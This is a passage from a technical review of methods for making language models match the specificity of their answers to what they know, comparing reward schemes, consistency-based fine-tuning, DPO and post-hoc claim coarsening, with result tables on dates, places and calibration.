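| Method | Flowers, food and pets: specificity | Correctness | Harmonic mean | Cars and aircraft: specificity | Correctness | Harmonic mean |
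|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.742 | 0.846 | 0.790 | 0.555 | 0.919 | 0.692 |
| Told to "be specific" | 0.816 | 0.832 | 0.822 | 0.652 | 0.890 | 0.751 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.935 | 0.807 | 0.866 | 0.789 | 0.857 | 0.814 |
| Reward for exact answers only | 0.875 | 0.785 | 0.825 | 0.825 | 0.833 | 0.821 |
| SpeciaRL | 0.920 | 0.848 | 0.883 | 0.818 | 0.855 | 0.830 |

On flowers, food and pets, SpeciaRL made the model much more specific with almost no change in average correctness, although correctness on food fell from 0.868 to 0.811. On cars and aircraft, correctness fell. For every 100 photos of these, the model gave about 22 more exact answers and 41 more that were one level more general, but also 6 more wrong ones. Most of the additional wrong answers were on aircraft, where the error rate rose from 6.7% to 20.9%.

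The way SpeciaRL sets its standard may explain some of the errors. Suppose nine of the ten answers are guesses at the species, each with an independent 30% chance of being right. A tenth answer of "warbler" earns the reward only if all nine guesses are wrong, which happens about 4% of the time, while another guess has a 30% chance of earning it. So once guessing is common, another guess is more likely to earn the reward, even when most guesses are wrong. But "warbler" would be the better answer if the other nine were all "warbler" too.

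A simpler reward, which gave 1 for an exact answer, 0.75 for a less specific one and 0.5 for a generic one, did nearly as well as SpeciaRL. On flowers, food and pets, its harmonic mean was 0.878, compared with SpeciaRL's 0.883. Its answers were less specific than SpeciaRL's, at 0.884, but more often correct, at 0.874. Increasing the number of answers per photo from 10 to 15 lowered SpeciaRL's harmonic mean to 0.824, a much larger change than the difference between the two rewards. The experiments therefore support giving some credit to correct but less specific answers more strongly than they support the adaptive standard.

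## Matching the level of detail to what the model knows

A reward for detail or a penalty for errors can change how detailed a model's answers are on average without teaching it which answers to make exact. Suppose a model answers 100 questions about birth dates and gets the year right 95% of the time, both for the half of the people it knows well and for the other half. It also gets the exact date right 95% of the time for the people it knows well, but only 20% of the time for the others.

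Under the earlier scoring rule, a correct day earns 1, a correct year 0.54 and an error −1. The model scores 15 out of 100 if it always gives the day and 46 if it always gives the year. It scores 68 if it gives the day for the people it knows well and the year for the others. If it gives the year for a randomly chosen half and the day for the rest, it scores only 31, even though the average level of detail is the same.

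To show that training has taught a model to match detail to what it knows, researchers should show that the model does better than it would by answering every question at the best single level of detail, not just that its answers became coarser and more often correct. Ellinger and Groh made this comparison with four models of 1.2 to 31 billion parameters.

### Training on what a model's own answers share

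The researchers asked each model where and when prominent people were born and died. The model answered each question 20 times, with enough randomness for the answers to vary. The training target was the most specific value that at least 16 of the 20 answers shared. If at least 16 answers were usable but fewer than 16 agreed on any value, the target was "I don't know".

For example, all 20 of Gemma's answers put David Lean's death in April 1991, so the target gave only the month and year, which are correct. Nineteen of Ministral's 20 answers gave Judy Garland's date of birth as 10 June 1922, so its target gave the full date.

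A program then rewrote the model's answers to express the target, keeping their wording where possible. The researchers trained the model to reproduce these rewritten answers using supervised fine-tuning, which involves no preference pairs.

The targets differed greatly between models. For the smallest model, LFM2.5-1.2B, 89 targets were an exact day, 728 were a century and 748 were "I don't know". For Gemma 4 31B, 1,318 were an exact day and only 105 were "I don't know".

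However, a model's answers can agree and still be wrong. All 20 of Gemma's answers gave the same wrong year for Harold Urey's birth, and the trained model repeated it.

A much smaller set of 69 to 85 examples covered other facts, such as who founded a company. To test whether the model recognised a correct answer, the researchers checked whether it gave that answer a higher probability than each of 20 wrong ones, under three wordings of the question. The target was the most specific answer that passed, provided that every less specific one passed too.

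### Comparison with the best fixed level

For the comparison, Ellinger and Groh shortened the untrained model's answers to one fixed level of detail, such as the year, and chose the level that scored best on the test questions. This favours the fixed level, since a developer wouldn't know in advance which one would score best.

The table shows the results for dates, per 100 questions. The numbers of wrong answers and abstentions follow from the published scores.

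| Model | Method | Right | Wrong | No answer | Credit for correct detail | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5-1.2B | Century at most | 87.1 | 12.3 | 0.6 | 15.7 | 3.40 |
| | Trained | 56.0 | 14.5 | 29.6 | 18.0 | 3.49 |
| Ministral 3 3B | Year at most | 74.5 | 25.2 | 0.3 | 40.2 | 15.04 |
| | Trained | 69.5 | 10.4 | 20.1 | 40.0 | 29.59 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Year at most | 84.0 | 16.0 | 0.0 | 45.3 | 29.25 |
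| | Trained | 70.1 | 19.5 | 10.4 | 57.0 | 37.50 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Year at most | 83.3 | 15.1 | 1.6 | 44.9 | 29.85 |
| | Trained | 62.6 | 35.8 | 1.6 | 51.4 | 15.52 |

Qwen's result is closest to what the training was meant to achieve. The trained model made slightly more errors than the fixed-level baseline, but its correct answers contained enough extra detail to make up for them. The evidence isn't conclusive, though, because the 95% confidence interval for its lead of 8.25 includes zero (−0.29 to 16.44).

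Ministral's lead is larger and statistically clearer, but it has a different source. The trained model earned almost the same credit for detail as the fixed level, so its whole advantage came from making fewer errors. It abstained on a fifth of the questions. This is an improvement under this scoring rule, but it is better evidence that the model learned when to abstain than that it learned when to give the day.

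For LFM, training did no better than always giving the century. The trained Gemma did clearly worse than the fixed level. It kept more correct detail but made more than twice as many errors.

Gemma's training targets probably explain much of this. On a separate set of people, the date targets had a utility of only 26.37, so even a model that reproduced them perfectly might have scored below the fixed level. Gemma often gave the same wrong date at least 16 times out of 20. Requiring all 20 answers to agree would have raised the targets' utility to 35.66 and reduced the share of questions with a target only from 91% to 86%. But Ellinger and Groh wanted one threshold for all four models and didn't retrain Gemma with a stricter one.

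The results for places look more like a general move towards caution. Before training, Ministral gave a correct answer for 44% of places and nearly always named the city. After training, it gave a correct answer for 32%, a wrong answer for 6% and no answer for the remaining 62%. Its correct answers earned an average credit of 0.35, less than the credit for naming the country. Its utility still rose from −11.97 to 4.83, because the untrained model had been wrong so often.

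Training also wasn't always better than methods that leave the model unchanged. Yona and colleagues introduced one such method, which samples several answers and asks the model for the most specific answer consistent with all of them. With 20 samples, this gave Ministral a utility of 16.58 on places, compared with 4.83 for the trained model. For Gemma, an instruction to give a broader answer when unsure scored 33.03 on places, compared with 16.52 for the trained model, but only 7.35 on dates.

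### Whether answers became coarser when confidence was low

Ellinger and Groh also tested directly for a uniform shift, in which training makes all answers coarser regardless of the model's confidence. They measured the untrained model's confidence by the average log-probability of the words in its answer. For each type of question, they compared the least confident quarter of answers with the most confident quarter. If the shift were uniform, answers in the two quarters should change about equally often.

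The test questions came from SimpleQA, TruthfulQA and a set covering four kinds of fact that didn't appear in the training data. On all three sets, all four models were more likely to make their answers less specific when their original confidence was low. The odds of this when confidence was low were 11.26 times as high for Qwen on the unfamiliar kinds of fact, but only 1.31 times as high for LFM on SimpleQA.

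Less confident answers might simply have had more detail to lose, so the researchers adjusted for the original answer's length and an automatic measure of its detail. The association remained in every case, although it became uncertain for some models on TruthfulQA. Even two human annotators agreed on how the answers compared in detail only 68% of the time, so the exact sizes of these effects are uncertain. Still, the association is good evidence that training didn't just make every answer coarser by the same amount.

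A model can respond to its confidence and still give worse answers overall. After training, Gemma's share of correct answers on the unfamiliar kinds of fact rose from 25% to 36%, but its share of wrong answers rose from 24% to 61% because it almost stopped abstaining. In one set of comparisons, the untrained Gemma gave the better response 1,103 times. In 916 of those cases, it abstained and the trained model answered wrongly.

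Gemma's training included few abstentions, and it seems to have learned to answer even on subjects where it used to decline. The three smaller models did better on the same test. Qwen's answer after training was better than its original answer in 39% of comparisons and worse in 12%, with no winner in the rest.

### What the ablations show

Because of limited computing power, the researchers tested variations of the method only on LFM. They compared supervised fine-tuning, a contrastive loss, and a combination of the two. They also varied the weight of the "I don't know" examples in the fine-tuning loss.

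| Training of LFM2.5-1.2B | Dates: accuracy | Dates: utility | Places: accuracy | Places: utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive loss alone | 28.08% | −46.98 | 31.54% | −27.23 |
| Both losses, abstentions at full weight | 50.79% | 6.34 | 33.08% | −3.43 |
| Both losses, abstentions at half weight | 62.46% | 6.93 | 43.08% | −6.79 |
| Fine-tuning, abstentions at full weight | 53.00% | 6.34 | 37.69% | −1.27 |
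| Fine-tuning, abstentions at half weight | 64.04% | 8.31 | 48.85% | −0.13 |
| Fine-tuning, no abstentions | 79.18% | 1.41 | 68.85% | −4.93 |

Ellinger and Groh give no formula for their contrastive loss and don't say which answers it contrasts, so this result isn't a test of DPO, even though DPO also contrasts a preferred answer with a rejected one. Their loss may have no reference model, for example, or may compare more than two answers at once.

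The contrastive loss clearly did badly on its own. The difference between fine-tuning and the combination is much less certain. With abstentions at full weight, the two had the same utility on dates. With abstentions at half weight, fine-tuning led by only 1.4 points, while the confidence interval for LFM's comparison with the fixed level extended about six points in each direction. LFM barely did better than always giving the century, so these results may not apply to models that know more.

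Removing the abstentions raised accuracy on dates from 64.04% to 79.18% but lowered utility from 8.31 to 1.41, so accuracy alone is a poor guide. If the model then answered every question, its correct answers earned about 0.28 credit on average, less than the 0.36 for naming the right decade. It was right more often mainly because it gave very broad answers where it would otherwise have abstained, and it was still wrong about a fifth of the time.

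Another control tested whether the gains came simply from training LFM on rewritten versions of its own answers. The researchers trained it on single answers, rewritten but left at their original level of detail, and its utility on dates was −75.61, slightly below the untrained model's −73.52. With the same questions and the same number of answers, training on targets based on agreement between samples raised utility to 3.51, so the gain came from that agreement.

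### A conditional rule learned from preference pairs

Preference training can also teach a model to act differently depending on the evidence. Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Resist, Update, Reject*, trained models to decide when to change an answer after someone contradicts it. The correct decision depends on two numbers, the strength of the model's original evidence and the reliability of that person.

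Suppose some clues make answer A 80% likely, so the odds are 4 to 1 in its favour. A source then says that the answer is B and that it is right 75% of the time. This is 3 to 1 evidence for B, so the combined odds are 4 to 3 for A and the model should keep its answer. If the clues had made A only 70% likely, the odds would have been 7 to 3, and the same source would have been enough to change the answer. In general, the model should switch only when the source's reliability is higher than the probability of the original answer.

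Yang and Yeung first tested labels that don't depend on reliability. They trained Qwen2.5-7B to hold its answer against pressure alone and to accept a contradiction from a source that gave reasons, and they varied the weight on accepting contradictions. Before this training, the model accepted a reliable source 67% of the time and rejected a useless one 52% of the time. At zero weight, it never accepted the reliable source and rejected the useless one 85% of the time. At the highest weight, it accepted the reliable source 97% of the time but never rejected the useless one.

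Changing the weight only made the model more or less willing to change its answer, because it couldn't learn from the labels how to tell the sources apart. Pairs about dates have the same weakness if the preferred answer is always the year.

The researchers then built a balanced set of cases in which the correct decision varied with both numbers. They compared several ways of learning from it.

| Training of Qwen2.5-7B | Correct decisions |
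|---|---|
| None | 64% |
| The rule given as an instruction, no training | 72% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on the correct responses | 50% |
| DPO | 85% |
| DPO, with the two kinds of decision on separate items | 80% |
| IPO, another loss for preference pairs | 86% |

DPO, unlike supervised fine-tuning, taught the model to require a more reliable source when its original evidence was stronger. DPO had the same effect on Llama-3.1-8B, which made 87% of decisions correctly after training, up from 60% before.

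The result for separate items helps anyone building pairs about dates, because a single question usually favours either the exact date or the year. In this experiment, at least, the model didn't need to see both decisions on the same item.

The claim that the rule extends to new reliability values is weaker than the 66% accuracy on values missing from the training data suggests. A model that never changed its answer would be right in 10 of 16 cases, or 62.5%, if the test used every combination of those values and the four levels of original evidence equally often. The trained model was correct 81% of the time when the prompt gave reliability as a percentage instead of a decimal, but only 43% of the time when the prompt used counts, such as "3 of 4".

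### Why the two experiments favour different training

Preference pairs did better than imitation in Yang and Yeung but worse in Ellinger and Groh. Differences between the tasks could explain both results, so neither paper shows which method is generally better for matching detail to what the model knows.

The most important difference is where the model gets its information. In the test of contradicting sources, the prompt includes the source's reliability and the clues needed to work out the original probability. When a model answers a question about a birth date, the prompt contains nothing about how well the model knows the person. The model has to use some internal sign of its own uncertainty, which may be weak or wrong.

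The training targets also differ. Ellinger and Groh's targets are values the model already gives in at least 16 of 20 attempts, so fine-tuning mostly makes common answers more common and removes details that vary. In the other experiment, the model may rarely give the correct response. That response may also share most of its words with the wrong one, since both are short reports in the same format. Much of the training signal in supervised fine-tuning then comes from the shared words, while DPO's signal comes from the difference between the responses. This explanation is possible, but neither study tested it.

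The comparison between losses doesn't fully isolate the effect of the loss either. The DPO run included an extra term that raised the likelihood of the chosen response, so it combined preference training with some imitation. All the methods used the same basic recipe, which may have suited DPO better than fine-tuning.

Yang and Yeung also added an independent audit of the source's reliability and had the source claim a different figure. After training, the model followed the audit only 25% of the time, down from 46%. It had learned to use the source's own figure, even when there was good reason to doubt it.

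Pairs about dates could teach a similar shortcut. If most exact dates in the training data belong to famous people, a model may learn to give exact dates for anyone who seems famous, regardless of how confident it is. A good test would include famous people whose birthdays the model doesn't know and obscure people whose birthdays it does.

### DPO and the match between confidence and correctness

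A model can match its level of detail to what it knows only if something in it distinguishes answers that are likely to be correct from doubtful ones. In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) measured how the training method affects this ability. They trained Qwen3-4B on the same data with supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and DPO, then compared its confidence with its accuracy on seven tasks.

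For multiple-choice tasks, confidence was the probability the model gave to its chosen answer. For open questions, the model was asked whether its own answer was correct, and confidence was measured by comparing the probabilities of "Yes" and "No".

They measured AUROC and calibration error. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence.

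| Qwen3-4B | Accuracy | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 78.18% | 0.806 | 0.163 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.00% | 0.879 | 0.034 |
| Reinforcement learning | 80.58% | 0.809 | 0.135 |
| DPO | 81.28% | 0.785 | 0.117 |

DPO made confidence slightly worse at separating correct answers from wrong ones, but it reduced the calibration error. Xie and colleagues attribute that reduction to the model being right more often. The model was still badly overconfident on many questions. In one group of answers to TriviaQA questions, it had 62% accuracy and an average confidence of nearly 100%. After supervised fine-tuning, a similar group had 64% accuracy and 64% confidence.

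The formula derived earlier for the best reward gap helps explain the overconfidence. Suppose that "Yes" is the correct response in 60% of cases that look alike to the model. Supervised fine-tuning has its lowest loss when the model gives "Yes" a probability of 60%. DPO instead multiplies the reference model's odds by

$$\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta} = 1.5^{20} \approx 3{,}300,$$

because the study used $\beta = 0.05$. If the reference model's odds were even, the probability of "Yes" becomes more than 99.9%. Training usually stops before this point, but it pushes confidence in that direction.

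The choice of rejected answers limits what the study shows about false detail. For multiple-choice questions and self-checks, the rejected answer was a wrong option chosen at random. For TriviaQA and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it was an empty string. Pairs with an empty string teach the model to prefer a correct answer to no answer, but not to prefer "1879" to a false exact date.

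The average fall in AUROC also comes almost entirely from GSM8K, where AUROC dropped from 0.773 to 0.629. On the other six tasks, it averaged 0.812 before DPO and 0.811 after. On TriviaQA without supporting documents, the task closest to recalling dates, AUROC rose from 0.829 to 0.851. The study is therefore good evidence that DPO leaves models overconfident, but weaker evidence that it destroys their ability to recognise errors.

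An overconfident model can still choose the right level of detail. If it gives the year whenever the year is the better choice, doing so with a probability of 99.9% instead of 70% does no harm. Overconfidence becomes a problem when another program uses those probabilities to decide whether to trust, check or shorten an answer.

### Coarsening an answer after the model writes it

A developer can also leave the model alone and make its answers less specific afterwards. Selective Abstraction, the method of Goren and colleagues, does this in several steps:

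1. The model writes an answer and divides it into short claims.
2. It states how confident it is in each claim.
3. For each claim below a chosen threshold, it writes a series of less specific versions and rates its confidence in them.
4. The method keeps the most specific version above the threshold, or drops the claim if there isn't one.
5. The model combines the selected claims into a new text.

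On LongFact, Selective Abstraction's average error rate was 13% lower than with deletion of doubtful claims, compared with 21% lower on biographies. Its error rate was only 7–8% lower than that of a closer competitor, which let the model rewrite each doubtful claim once, without a series of versions to choose from. Most of Selective Abstraction's advantage over deletion therefore seems to come from simply allowing less specific claims.

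Asking the model to adjust its detail while writing worked less well. When both methods kept the same amount of information, this method's error rate was about 12 percentage points higher on biographies and 10 points higher on LongFact.

The confidence threshold lets a developer choose between detail and reliability, but the model's stated confidence isn't a reliable estimate of accuracy. In one example, Qwen3-30B explained how the Ice Bucket Challenge spread, and the fact-checker found no support for 55% of its claims. With the threshold at 90, the rewritten answer kept 67% of the information, and 35% of its claims still lacked support. Goren and colleagues suggest using test prompts whose claims have already been checked to choose the threshold. In their experiments, this brought the error rate close to the target, with some variation.

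The same example shows how editing claims separately can make a text misleading. According to the original answer, the campaign raised $115 million in eight weeks and another $2.8 million in the 2010s. The rewrite omits the first figure and keeps the second, so $2.8 million looks like the total.

Claim-level specificity control, from Huang and colleagues, uses evidence instead of the model's stated confidence. It can only keep each claim, replace it with one broader version or leave it out. A separate scorer estimates how well the available evidence supports the original and the broader version. The method is therefore better suited to answers based on documents than to facts a model recalls.

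On LongFact, the method raised the researchers' utility score from 0.846 for the unedited drafts to 0.913 and kept 93.8% of the original specificity. Deleting doubtful claims without offering broader versions scored 0.902, so the broader versions added only 0.011.

Choosing good thresholds mattered much more. With thresholds fixed in advance, the same method scored 0.852, barely above the unedited drafts. The better version used a separate set of labelled claims to find thresholds that scored well while keeping a cautious estimate of the share of unsupported claims below 10%. A perfect scorer would have reached 0.936, so better checking could add about twice as much as the broader versions did.

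Both methods add work to every answer because the system must extract claims, write alternatives and score them. Goren and colleagues report that the total delay is comparable to the delay from longer reasoning. Huang and colleagues' method also needs evidence for every question and labelled claims to set up the scorer and thresholds. Training takes a lot of computation up front, including generating 20 answers per training question in Ellinger and Groh's method, but the trained model then generates only one answer per question. However, its level of caution is set during training, while a developer can change a threshold for medical questions without retraining the model.
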